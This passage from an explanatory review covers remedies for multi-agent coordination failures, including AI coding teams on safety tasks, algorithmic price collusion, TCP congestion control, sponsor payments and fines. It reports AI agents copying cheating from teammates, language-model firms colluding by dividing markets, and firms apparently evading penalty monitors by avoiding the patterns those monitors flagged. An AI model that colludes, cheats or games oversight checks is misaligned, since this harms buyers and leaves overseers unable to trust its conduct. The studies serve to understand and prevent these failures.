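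|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 | +59 |
| Opus 4.7 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 | +36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 | +35 |
| Opus 4.1 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 | +5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 | +1 |

Teams reliably reached the same range as single agents, including single agents given an extra safety reminder, only when they had both the document and the lead. With Mythos Preview, teams with both caught considerably more cases than the single agent, and so also treated more patients and spent more.

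Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model check the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing. The safety lead seems to work by restoring these habits. The document had almost no effect on them and seems instead to have made each coder's decisions more cautious, which would explain why the two measures complement each other. But the link between the habits and the results is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the arrangements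 at random but not the habits.

The explanation is weaker for the second software task, a recommender that picks 50 news articles from a set in which half are misinformation. The most widely read articles were mostly false, so safety again conflicted with the business goal. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. The document and lead together still recovered about two thirds of that advantage, but the lead alone recovered very little. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, however, an independent ethics lead was enough to bring the team above the single agent.

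Solo tests were therefore a poor guide to how these teams behaved. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so even a team's results on one task did not predict its results on others. Coding agents that seldom cheat alone have also copied cheating from teammates, although one model did not. All the agents in *Aligning AI Teams* were Claude models, and Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the two OpenAI models they tried. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled with the email format its team needed.

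#### A failure without conflicting interests

These teams' failure was what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, not a social dilemma. The agents had the same goals, and a coder that tested the whole program would not have helped its teammates at its own expense. The outcome may not even have been an equilibrium. If a coder's payoff was the success of the whole project, it could have done better by testing the whole program. Only if its payoff was finishing its own module did it have no reason to check the rest.

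This makes the remedy easier than it would be in a market. Nobody has to give up anything for the safety lead to succeed, and one operator controls all nine agents. Appointing a similar lead would not help among competing sellers, because the agent that insisted on low prices would have different interests from the rest.

The remedy also has features of both kinds of fix. It consisted entirely of written instructions, which suggests an agent-level fix. But telling all eight coders to take responsibility for the whole system did not work reliably, and giving that job to one of them worked much better. The outcome depended on how the team divided responsibility, which is a rule of the interaction.

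### Sellers that learn from prices they did not charge

Among pricing algorithms, changing the learning rule can be enough. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two sellers of the same product, which costs them 2 a unit. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, up to a price of 10, and split evenly if the prices match. Competing sellers would charge 2.03 or 2.13, and a monopolist would charge 10.

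Each seller's program keeps an estimated profit for each of 100 possible prices and always charges the price with the highest estimate. The programs are designed to maximize only current profit and store no past prices, so they cannot punish each other. Every estimate starts out higher than any profit the seller could make, so the program tries many prices and lowers its estimate for each one.

The simplest rule updates only the estimate for the price just charged. In 100 simulations, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. Another rule also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all 100 estimates. With that rule, every simulation ended at 2.13, after about 105 periods instead of several thousand.

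The simple rule fails because its estimates go out of date. A program may try a price of 5 when its rival charges 4, earn nothing, and lower its estimate of the profit from charging 5. If both programs later charge 8, each earns a good profit and stays there. A price of 5 would now win the whole market, but the program does not charge it and so never corrects the estimate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) supports the simulations with a proof that, in a version with only two prices, sellers that update both estimates always end up at the lower price.

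The full calculation requires a seller to know its rival's price and how customers respond to prices. Asker and colleagues therefore tried a rule that assumes only that a higher price never increases sales. Suppose a seller charges 6 and sells half a unit. At a price of 8 it would have sold no more, so it could have earned at most (8 − 2) × ½ = 3. If its estimate for 8 is higher than 3, the program lowers the estimate. This rule brought final prices down to between 2.03 and 3.84.

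*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares this with other remedies. Random experimentation worked less well. Even when sellers experimented for 10,000 periods and were still choosing at random about 40% of the time at the end, the median price was 4.15. Bichler and colleagues cite other work in which enough experimentation eliminated collusion, so the result may depend on the details. Adding competitors also helped. With the simple rule, prices ended above the competitive level in all simulations with two sellers, 72% of those with three, 20% with four and 12% with five.

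The better rule is less effective when the sellers' programs give weight to future profits and base their prices on each other's last prices. The median price was 6.25 in that case, compared with 10 under the simple rule and a competitive level of about 2.5. A program can use the rival's current price to calculate what a price cut would have earned today, but it cannot calculate how the rival would have responded tomorrow. It can therefore keep predicting retaliation, either because it has never tested that prediction or because the rival really would retaliate. Correcting incomplete learning in each agent does not necessarily eliminate high prices sustained by predicted retaliation.

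#### One corrected seller is enough, but no seller wants to be it

In the simpler market without memory, a single seller with the better rule brings both sellers' prices down to 2.13, so the premise that one agent's change barely matters is false here.

The seller, however, has no reason to make the change. At the typical price of 8.34, the two sellers split the market and each earns about 3.17 a period. At 2.13, each earns about 0.06. A seller whose rival uses the simple rule therefore earns far more by using it too. If the rival uses the better rule, prices are competitive either way. The simple rule is never worse for the seller and sometimes much better, so two firms could both choose it without any agreement. When Asker and colleagues made the two products slightly different, the simple rule was strictly better in every case.

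Researchers dispute whether real firms would settle on such software. Frick discusses an argument by den Boer and colleagues that Q-learning may be an unstable choice, because a competitor could exploit the program while it is still learning. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) models a larger game in which designers choose the settings of their Q-learning programs. Letting experimentation fade, as most simulations do, is not a best response in this game. In the only symmetric pure-strategy equilibrium, designers keep the settings fixed and prices stay only slightly above the competitive level.

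*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reaches a less comforting result with a different set of choices. Firms choose among strategies built on pretrained programs that use Q-learning, language models or UCB, a rule that favours options it has tried less often. When the firms had equal costs, each method had at least one equilibrium that led to collusive prices. Competition between designers may thus drive out collusive software or preserve it, depending on what software is available. A regulator could instead require sellers to use a better learning rule, but would probably need access to their code to check that they complied.

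### How changing the senders saved the Internet

The Internet is the best-known example of an entire system rescued by fixing individual agents. In October 1986, data flow between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced this and later collapses to the way computers sent data.

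Computers send data in packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. If no acknowledgement comes in time, the sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. On a busy network, packets wait in queues and acknowledgements arrive late, so senders resend packets that are only delayed. The duplicates make the queues longer, which delays more acknowledgements. The recommended timer could cope only with loads of up to about 30% of the network's capacity.

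Jacobson and Mike Karels changed the senders rather than the network. They added seven algorithms to the Berkeley Unix version of TCP, the protocol that governs how computers exchange most Internet data. One estimates how much delays vary, so that the sender does not resend too soon. Another, slow start, begins with a single packet and doubles the number in transit after each round trip. A third treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, so it cuts the number of packets in transit by a fixed proportion after a loss and otherwise raises it by a small constant amount.

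This last rule also pushes senders towards equal shares. Suppose two senders on the same link have 12 and 4 packets in transit when a loss occurs, and both halve their numbers, to 6 and 2. If each then adds one packet at a time until the total is 16 again, they reach 10 and 6. After the next loss and recovery, they reach 9 and 7. The difference shrinks because every loss halves it and the equal increases leave it unchanged.

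Much of the fix benefits whoever adopts it. In Jacobson's test on a link that could carry 20 kilobytes a second, a sender without slow start achieved 7 because it wasted the rest on duplicates. With slow start, it achieved 16 in the first ten seconds and would have averaged 19 over a minute. A user would want slow start even if nobody else adopted it, but much of the benefit of slowing down after a loss goes to other users of the link. This practice spread partly because most users take the TCP software that comes with their operating system, so a handful of developers could change a very large number of senders. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* describes the solution as still in use.

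#### Greedy senders and fair routers

In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker objects that rules of this kind work only if nearly everyone cooperates. A user can gain without breaking the TCP rules by opening several connections at once. If one user opens ten connections and another opens one, and all eleven slow down in the same way, the first user gets about ten elevenths of the link. Many applications also bypassed TCP and controlled their own sending rates.

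Shenker's alternative is to let users be selfish and change the switches that forward their packets. The model has one switch with a capacity of 1, which several users share. User *i* sends at rate *r*ᵢ and has an average of *c*ᵢ packets waiting. If the switch forwards packets in order of arrival, then

*c*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ / (1 − total rate of all users)

so each user's traffic lengthens everyone's queue. Suppose a light user sends at 0.2 and a heavy user at 0.6. The light user has 1 packet waiting on average and the heavy user has 3. If the heavy user increases to 0.7, the light user's queue doubles to 2.

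Under Shenker's *Fair Share* rule, the switch gives top priority to the light user's packets and to an equal amount of the heavy user's traffic. The rest of the heavy user's packets have to wait. The light user has a third of a packet waiting on average, whether the heavy user sends at 0.6 or 0.7. The heavy user's average queue grows from 3.7 to 8.7 packets, so the extra traffic mostly delays its sender.

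Shenker proves that Fair Share guarantees a single, fair equilibrium, which selfish users can find quickly by adjusting their rates and keeping whatever works better. Forwarding packets in order of arrival guarantees none of this. Fully cooperative users could reach the most efficient outcome, but no rule at the switch can guarantee it when users are selfish. Changing the switch therefore gives up some potential efficiency to protect against cheating. The proofs cover only one switch with a simple pattern of traffic, though practical methods called *fair queuing* follow the same idea.

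TCP also has to share the network with newer algorithms. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* recounts how TCP Vegas, proposed in 1994, used rising delay as an early warning of congestion, before any packets were lost. A sender that slows down when delay rises risks losing bandwidth to others on the link that wait for a loss. Google's BBR also takes delay into account, but its original version did not slow down after every loss, so it could take more than an equal share of bandwidth from senders that did. Neither algorithm is malfunctioning in these cases. The old rule of slowing down after a loss produced fair shares only because nearly every sender followed it.

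### A few cars in a traffic wave

On a busy road, traffic can stop and start without an accident or a bottleneck. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards through the line. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, reproduced such waves with more than 20 cars on a circular track. They then damped the waves by controlling the speed of a single car, less than 5% of the traffic, so that it drove more smoothly instead of closing every gap ahead.

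A single controlled car has so much influence because the cars behind it cannot overtake on a one-lane track and have to follow its steadier speed. The correction spreads the same way the disturbance does, through each car's response to the one ahead. The controlled car need not lose much by driving more smoothly, since speeding up to close a gap and then braking again saves little time and wastes fuel.

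A motorway is a harder test, because other drivers can move into the space that a smoothly driven car leaves ahead of it. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium sent 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Controlled cars made up a much smaller share of traffic there than on the track, and traffic varies from day to day, so their effect is much harder to isolate. The track experiment shows that a few agents can calm a whole group, but it doesn't show how many would be needed on an open road.

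### The conditions for an agent-level fix

The share of agents that must change varies widely. Changing one seller out of two was enough in the simplest pricing market, and changing one car in about twenty was enough on the circular track, but fair sharing under TCP needs almost every sender. The share depends on how strongly one agent's behaviour affects the others, and on whether the others follow it or take advantage of it.

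Who controls those agents matters just as much. An operator of AI teams can appoint a safety lead in each one, and the developers of a few operating systems could change most of the Internet's senders. But pricing software belongs to the sellers, who profit from the high prices. A technically simple correction may therefore never happen, while a much larger one meets little resistance.

The corrected agents must also be able to compete with uncorrected ones. Slow start meets this condition because it speeds up the sender's own connection. A restaurant assistant that holds only one table at a time does not, because its user has fewer options than the users of other assistants.

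Whether such a correction is worthwhile can depend on the number of companies. Suppose an assistant company stops hoarding tables, and the freed tables go to diners in proportion to each company's share of users. If the company has 90% of users, its own customers get 90% of those tables, which may well make up for their lost flexibility. If it is one of ten equal companies, 90% of the tables go to its competitors' customers, though only its own customers lose flexibility. Such a company would probably stop hoarding only if all ten did so together, or if restaurants charged a deposit.

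## Changing what agents are paid

If restaurants take a deposit and return it when the diner arrives, an ordinary customer pays nothing, but an assistant that books ten tables and cancels nine loses nine deposits. If that loss outweighs the value of the extra choice, the assistant books one table and the restaurants never keep anyone's money. Payoff design is cheapest when, as here, agents change their behaviour because they expect a payment, and then nobody has to make it. Some harmful equilibria can be escaped this way, but others need payments that continue indefinitely.

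### Promises that cost nothing

In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag alone gets 0, which is why agents that are unsure of each other hunt hare. Suppose a sponsor outside the game promises 3.1 points to anyone who ends up hunting stag alone. One agent's payoffs are then:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 + 3.1 = 3.1 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag now gives each agent a higher payoff whatever the other does, which makes it a *dominant* action. Both agents therefore hunt stag, and since neither hunts alone, the sponsor pays nothing. Each agent still has to trust the sponsor but no longer has to trust the other agent.

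Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, worked out how far this idea extends. Their sponsor cannot change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do, and *k* is the most it will actually have to pay. They assume very little about the agents, only that none chooses an action if another action never does worse and sometimes does better. In any finite game where every agent has at least two actions, the lowest cost of securing a particular outcome is then

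*k* = the sum, over all agents, of the most each could gain by departing from that outcome alone.

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone, so the cost of securing one, *k*, is zero. A sponsor can move agents from one equilibrium to another for free, but has to pay for any outcome that is not an equilibrium.

The sponsor can promise different payments to different agents. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast server, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value to each. The sponsor wants them to use different servers, so it promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast one, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. Choosing the fast server becomes dominant for the first agent, and choosing the slow server becomes dominant for the second. They therefore use different servers and the sponsor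 again pays nothing, although the second agent earns less than the first.

Such a scheme works only if the sponsor can observe what the agents do and the agents believe that it will pay, as Monderer and Tennenholtz state. The second condition can be hard to meet even when the sponsor ends up paying nothing. With 500 pairs of stag hunters, up to 500 agents could end up hunting stag alone, so the sponsor needs a credible reserve of 1,550 points. Deposit insurance works similarly. Depositors who expect others to empty a bank have a reason to withdraw first, and a guarantee removes that reason only if they think the guarantor could pay.

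A sponsor could also have harmful aims. High prices can be an equilibrium when sellers compete repeatedly, so a trade association or software vendor could in principle move sellers to those prices with promises it never has to keep.

### Rewards and fines in the prisoner's dilemma

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so a sponsor has to pay for it. Each agent could gain 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting while the other cooperates, so *k* is 4. The cheapest scheme pays a cooperator 2 if the other agent also cooperates and slightly more than 1 if the other defects. Both agents then cooperate, and the sponsor pays 4 points every round for as long as it wants them to continue.

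Cooperation raises the agents' combined payoff from 2 to 6, so the reward costs exactly as much as the agents gain from cooperating. A sponsor might still find that worthwhile if outsiders benefit too. When the agents are programs, which are easy to create, rewarding each cooperating agent also gives operators a reason to run more agents just to collect the reward.

A fine avoids the expense of paying rewards. If the fine for each defection is slightly more than 2, defecting against a cooperator earns less than 3 and defecting against a defector earns less than −1. Cooperation is better in both cases, so no agent defects and no fines are paid. But imposing fines requires the power to take money from unwilling agents, while offering rewards requires only money.

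The fine must also grow as detection becomes less likely. For agents that maximise their average payoff, it must exceed the gain from defecting divided by the probability of detection. An authority that notices one defection in four must therefore charge more than 8 to outweigh a gain of 2.

Braess's network offers a similar choice. If nobody else uses the new link, a driver who takes it saves half a unit of time. A toll worth slightly more than that makes the link not worth taking, so drivers return to the two original routes. The toll has the same effect as closing the link and raises no revenue.

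### Paying agents while they learn

A simple learning program responds to the payoffs it has received or would have received, not to a sponsor's promises, so the sponsor may have to pay for a while before the program's behaviour changes. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, calculate how much this costs if the sponsor knows only that the agents are no-regret learners.

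In the stag hunt, suppose the sponsor promises 4 points to an agent that hunts stag alone. Stag then always earns 4 and hare always earns 3. Each time a learner hunts hare, it earns 1 point less than it would have by hunting stag, so the regret bound given earlier limits how often it can do so. For exponential weights, the limit is about 7% of 10,000 rounds. The sponsor pays an agent only when the other hunts hare, so it pays each agent at most 0.27 points a round on average.

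With a million rounds, the limits fall to 0.7% and 0.027 points. The total payment may still rise, since its limit grows from about 2,700 points per agent to about 27,000. But that is only a tenfold increase for a hundred times as many rounds, so the average payment per round approaches zero.

These are worst-case limits. Two agents that start at even odds and double an action's weight for every 4 points would cost the sponsor a total of only about 12 points per agent before they settled on stag. But the sponsor cannot count on paying so little if it doesn't know which learning rule the agents use.

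Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every no-regret learner. Such learners can keep making mistakes forever, provided the mistakes become rarer. For example, two learners could stay in the worse equilibrium except when the sponsor's offers make leaving profitable. In those rounds they switch to actions that earn a substantial payment, then go back. Each switch uses up part of the budget, so the sponsor can pay for only a limited number. The learners' total regret stays within the permitted limit, even though they spend almost all their time in the equilibrium the sponsor wanted them to leave.

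#### Why the rate is *T* to the power −1/4

The general scheme must also handle equilibria in which an agent is indifferent between the desired action and another. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the sponsor pays two amounts:

- a small bonus, α, to every agent that takes the desired action
- a further 1 to such an agent if somebody else departs from the plan

The second payment protects an agent from the other agents' mistakes. With it, the desired action is better than any alternative by at least α, whatever the others do.

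A larger bonus α teaches the agents faster, but the sponsor has to keep paying it after everyone complies. If an agent's regret per round is *r*, the agent departs from the plan in at most a share *r*/α of rounds. Leaving aside the number of agents, the average payment is at most about α + *r*/α, and setting α to the square root of *r* balances the two terms. Under standard learning rules, regret per round shrinks like *T*^(−1/2) over *T* rounds, so the payments and the departures both shrink at least as fast as *T*^(−1/4), which means the upper limit on each halves when there are sixteen times as many rounds.

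#### When the sponsor sees only the moves played

In a one-shot game such as the stag hunt, an agent's move is its whole strategy, so a sponsor that sees the moves sees the full strategies. In a game with several steps, a strategy also includes what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Suppose hunters choose in turn and the hunt ends as soon as one goes for hare. If the first hunter does so, the sponsor learns nothing about what the others would have done.

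This makes it hard to reward a hunter for choosing stag when the others would not. In the version Zhang and colleagues analyse, the sponsor can identify such a hunter only in rare rounds. It must pay a lot in those rounds, because smaller payments for stag in common situations would continue after everyone had switched. The payment needed grows with the number of hunters, so any fixed limit on payments is too low to steer a large enough group.

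If the sponsor can raise the limit over time, steering works again, but the guaranteed rate drops to *T*^(−1/8), so halving the bound on payments takes 256 times as many rounds. However, in tests on benchmark games, including a simplified form of poker, small fixed limits were usually enough to bring a standard learning algorithm exactly to the desired equilibrium.

All these results concern target outcomes that are already equilibria. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so the payments for it would have to continue at full size. Even in a stag hunt, whether agents keep hunting stag after the payments stop depends on how firmly they have learned to do so.

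### Ranking rules for pricing algorithms

An online marketplace decides which sellers shoppers see, so it can change what sellers earn without paying or fining them. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) study two ways to do this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*.

The simpler rule shows shoppers only the cheapest few sellers in a category. If the sellers compete, this drives prices down to cost, because a seller that charges more is no longer shown. Shoppers lose some variety, but in the 2020 version of their paper, Johnson and colleagues prove that shoppers gain overall if the marketplace shows more than about 37% of the sellers. With ten similar sellers, shoppers are better off if it shows four but worse off if it shows only three.

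If the sellers collude fully, the same rule harms shoppers no matter how many sellers it shows. The sellers all charge the same price and take turns being shown. That price is somewhat lower than before, but not low enough to make up for the lost variety.

The rule does make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose a marketplace has two sellers and shows only one. If both charge the monopoly price, each gets half the monopoly profit on average. A seller that slightly undercuts gets all of it once, and nothing afterwards if its rival responds by pricing at cost. When a seller values the next period's profit at 95% of today's, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did, continued collusion is worth ten times as much as undercutting. Collusion breaks down only if the seller values the next period's profit at less than half of today's. Fast repricing has the same effect as patience because the next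 period's profit arrives sooner.

The second rule protects a seller that cuts its price. The marketplace keeps giving that seller extra visibility in later periods unless it raises its price again or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose a seller cuts from €10 to €8 and the margin is €1. A rival that wants to punish the cut must go below €7 to take the customers back. This makes punishment more expensive and undercutting more attractive. In theory, full collusion breaks down even among sellers that are almost infinitely patient.

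Johnson and colleagues (2023) tested both rules on sellers that used Q-learning. The simple rule lowered prices, but not always by enough to compensate shoppers for the loss of variety, especially when the programs gave a lot of weight to future profits. In the best cases, it raised consumer surplus by more than 35%. The second rule lowered prices much further and in some cases raised consumer surplus by more than 75%. The researchers also conclude that marketplaces may need rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally, because such rules prevent the programs from taking turns and sharing the profits.

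The experiments do not establish whether the second rule works by weakening punishment, by correcting incomplete learning, or by both. Q-learning sellers often keep prices high because they have never found a profitable price cut, and a rule that rewards a cut over several periods makes the benefit easier to discover. The distinction may not matter to a marketplace operator who only wants lower prices.

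The rule has a drawback that the simulations hardly capture. It can treat two sellers differently even though they charge the same price today, because one of them cut its price first, and a seller whose costs rise loses its protection if it raises its price to cover them. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* (Courthoud, 2021) also found in simulations that a marketplace may prefer high prices, depending on how it charges sellers.

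### Fining language-model firms

*Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested monitoring and fines on language models that ran competing firms. Two firms make the same two products and decide each round how much of each to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Each firm sees recent quantities, prices and profits and keeps its own written notes, but the firms cannot message each other. Earlier research found that language models tend to divide up such markets, with each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival.

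The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the firms received only instructions to maximise profit. In the second, the prompt also banned coordination, market division and restricting output to raise prices, and warned that someone might be watching for violations. The third added a program that monitored the market and imposed penalties.

That program looked for four signs: firms changing output sharply in the same direction, firms' quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. When it found enough evidence, it penalised the firm in steps:

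1. A warning, with no financial penalty.
2. Fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
3. Suspension from the market for several rounds.

After two rounds of improved behaviour, a firm also earned a credit that it could use to lower its fine by one level. Every round, each firm read a notice listing its status, its penalties and its rival's status. The program never changed the quantities that firms chose.

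Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, across six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They rated collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and market concentration with the one-shot equilibrium.

| | No ban | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
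| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Monitoring and fines reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban did not reliably reduce it, and with two GPT-5 Mini firms the mean collusion level rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The program issued 427 of these fines, nearly five per run, whereas nobody would ever pay an ideal fine. It also issued 303 warnings and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The firms evidently kept testing the limits, or did not understand them, and the penalties pushed them back within those limits.

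The first level of fine may have been too low. A firm that pays 35% of its profit keeps 65%, so it still profits from colluding if collusion raises its profit by more than about 54%. The 75% fine deters collusion unless collusion at least quadruples profit. These figures assume that collusion is always detected, and they ignore the $200 minimum, later penalties and suspension. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express the same principle by requiring that the probability of enforcement times the expected penalty be at least as large as the gain from colluding.

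The experiment is good evidence that the whole package changed behaviour, but weaker evidence that the money did. The notices also told firms to diversify across products, reminded them every round and reported their progress, and no condition gave firms the same notices without the fines. Comparison with the written ban does not isolate the effect of money either, because the ban was a single fixed text.

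The program also penalised concentration and specialisation, the same two features the researchers used to measure collusion. Firms could therefore have learned to avoid the penalised patterns while still keeping output low. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Their main results concern how firms divided the market, not what buyers paid, and the fall in profits includes the fines.

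### Incentives described in a prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers many more situations, but with less realistic incentives. It contains 1,535 short scenarios built from a catalogue of AI risks, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Two copies of a model each choose once, without communicating. Across 15 models, the pairs reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios.

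The researchers then tried five remedies on six of the models: a message from the other side, a binding contract, a contract with penalties, a side payment and a recommendation from a trusted mediator. They added each one as a few sentences in the prompt. To describe the side payment, for example, they wrote that the other party would transfer "significant compensation" if the model chose a named action.

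All five raised the average share of best outcomes above the 62% baseline. Contracts added 3 percentage points and the mediator added 31. The mediator's recommendation came with no reward or penalty, so its success suggests that the models were not mainly responding to money. Every text named the desired action, so the models may simply have followed the hint. The experiment shows how models react to a description of an incentive, but not what they would do after repeatedly receiving a payment or how large that payment would have to be.

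Two of the remedies backfired in Chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. If both go straight, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. The contract text told each model that the other party had committed to swerving, and the message text told it that the other intended to. Many models therefore went straight, and crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages.

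It made sense for each model to go straight, because that is the best response to a driver who will certainly swerve. But both models received the same assurance about each other, and neither had committed to anything. A real contract binding even one driver to swerve would have prevented the crash, so the result shows the danger of unenforced promises more than of contracts.

### New York's congestion charge

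Some charges are meant to be paid. A city wants people to keep using its roads, so it has to charge drivers who are using them as intended. The earlier two-road example of the price of anarchy shows how to set such a charge. When 500 of the 1,000 drivers use the narrow road, one more driver delays each of the others by a thousandth of a minute, or half a minute in total. A toll worth half a minute makes each driver take that delay into account. The narrow road then takes half a minute to travel and carries a toll worth another half minute, which together equal the one-minute trip on the wide road, so the drivers split evenly. Economists call this toll a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

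Total travel time falls from 1,000 minutes to 750, but no driver is better off yet. Drivers on the narrow road pay a toll worth as much as the time they save, and drivers on the wide road still take a minute. The whole gain is the toll revenue, worth 250 minutes, so who benefits depends on how the city spends it.

Since January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll and spends the revenue on public transport, published its first evaluation a year later. Between January and October, 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone than before the toll, according to The Bond Buyer's *Congestion toll anniversary brings victory lap in New York*. The average peak-hour speed inside the zone rose by 4.6%.

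Speeds rose much more on the bridges and tunnels leading into the zone. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC, 27 million fewer vehicles* reports an average increase of 23% in the morning rush hour, and as much as 51% in the Holland Tunnel at peak times. A small cut in traffic can shorten a queue considerably where a road is close to its capacity. The cut here was a modest 11%, or about 73,000 vehicles a day, which implies that some 590,000 still enter.

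These are mostly comparisons of traffic before and after the toll, so other changes could have contributed. MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* reports more pedestrians than in 2024 and sales tax receipts up by over 6%, which count against a weaker local economy as the explanation. The evaluation also leaves out part of the first year, according to CiTTi Magazine's *New York congestion pricing cuts Manhattan traffic by 11% in first year*. Bloomberg Government's *NYC Taxis and Buses Pick Up Speed With Congestion Toll* (2026) reports that the Regional Plan Association, a planning organisation, separately found faster buses and taxis.

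A charge on one area can move the harm elsewhere. The MTA had predicted that more trucks would use the Cross-Bronx Expressway to avoid Manhattan. Streetsblog NYC's *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong and Is Changing New York* (2026) reports that this did not happen. It also cites Cornell University research that found 22% less air pollution in the toll zone during the first six months, and smaller falls in particulate pollution in all five boroughs. Streetsblog favours the toll, but the Cornell finding does not depend on its judgement.

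The toll raised more than $550 million in its first year. By the logic of the two-road example, much of the public benefit depends on how the MTA uses that money. The toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, which should show how strongly drivers respond to the price.

### Fees on trading messages

High-frequency trading firms use programs that post and cancel huge numbers of orders, often within fractions of a second. Each firm gains by reacting faster than its rivals, while exchanges, regulators and other traders must process the resulting messages. Charging firms for each message looks like the natural counterpart to a road toll.

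In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging brokers according to the number of messages they sent, including cancellations, to cover the cost of monitoring the market.

Such a fee can hurt ordinary investors, because many of these messages are useful. Market makers are firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and they earn the difference between the two prices. When news arrives, they must cancel their old offers quickly, or faster traders will trade with them at outdated prices. If every cancellation costs money, market makers have a reason to update their offers less often and to protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Other investors would then pay more to trade.

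In April 2012, Italy's stock exchange began charging traders whose orders greatly outnumbered their completed trades. In 2013, the Italian government added a tax of 0.02% on the value of orders that traders changed or cancelled within half a second, once such orders passed a set proportion of the total. The effect of that tax is hard to isolate because Italy began taxing share purchases in general at the same time.

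Every car that enters a crowded zone adds to the delay, whatever the purpose of its trip, but cancelled orders differ in their effects. A cancelled order may be part of an attempt to mislead other traders, or it may allow a market maker to offer a good price. A fee on all cancellations discourages both, so it could reduce the number of messages and still make trading more expensive for the investors whom such rules often aim to protect.

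### What payoff design requires

A payment can depend only on what the payer observes. New York can identify each vehicle that enters its congestion pricing zone, but a restaurant that charges for duplicate reservations has to recognise when one diner has booked under ten names. A payer can see sellers' prices, but usually not how a seller's program would have responded to a price cut. However, Monderer and Tennenholtz note that an administrator who runs other people's programs may be able to inspect them, and could then base payments on the programs' strategies instead of on the moves they produce.

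The payer must also know roughly what the agents stand to gain. A fine that is too small can do more than fail. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, it can turn the game into another one:

| Fine for each defection | Equilibria in pure strategies |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Both agents defect and pay the fine |
| Between 1 and 2 | One agent defects and pays, the other cooperates |
| More than 2 | Both agents cooperate and nobody pays |

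With a fine of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5, still more than the 3 from cooperating, but defecting against a defector earns −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. The game is now Chicken, so an agent that can convince the other it will defect can get the other to cooperate and then exploit it. An authority that saw defections fall by half might think the fine was starting to work, although one agent would now be cooperating while the other took advantage of it.

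Finally, the agent's objective has to include the payment. A navigation program that minimises travel time ignores a toll, however high, unless its user sets it to consider tolls. Likewise, a pricing program that counts only sales revenue and costs would still treat high prices as a success even if its owner were fined for collusion. Delay creates a similar problem, because competition authorities often take years to impose a fine. A program that updates its estimates after every sale cannot connect such a fine with the prices that caused it, so the fine can work only through the people who choose and configure the program.

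## Changing what agents can see of one another

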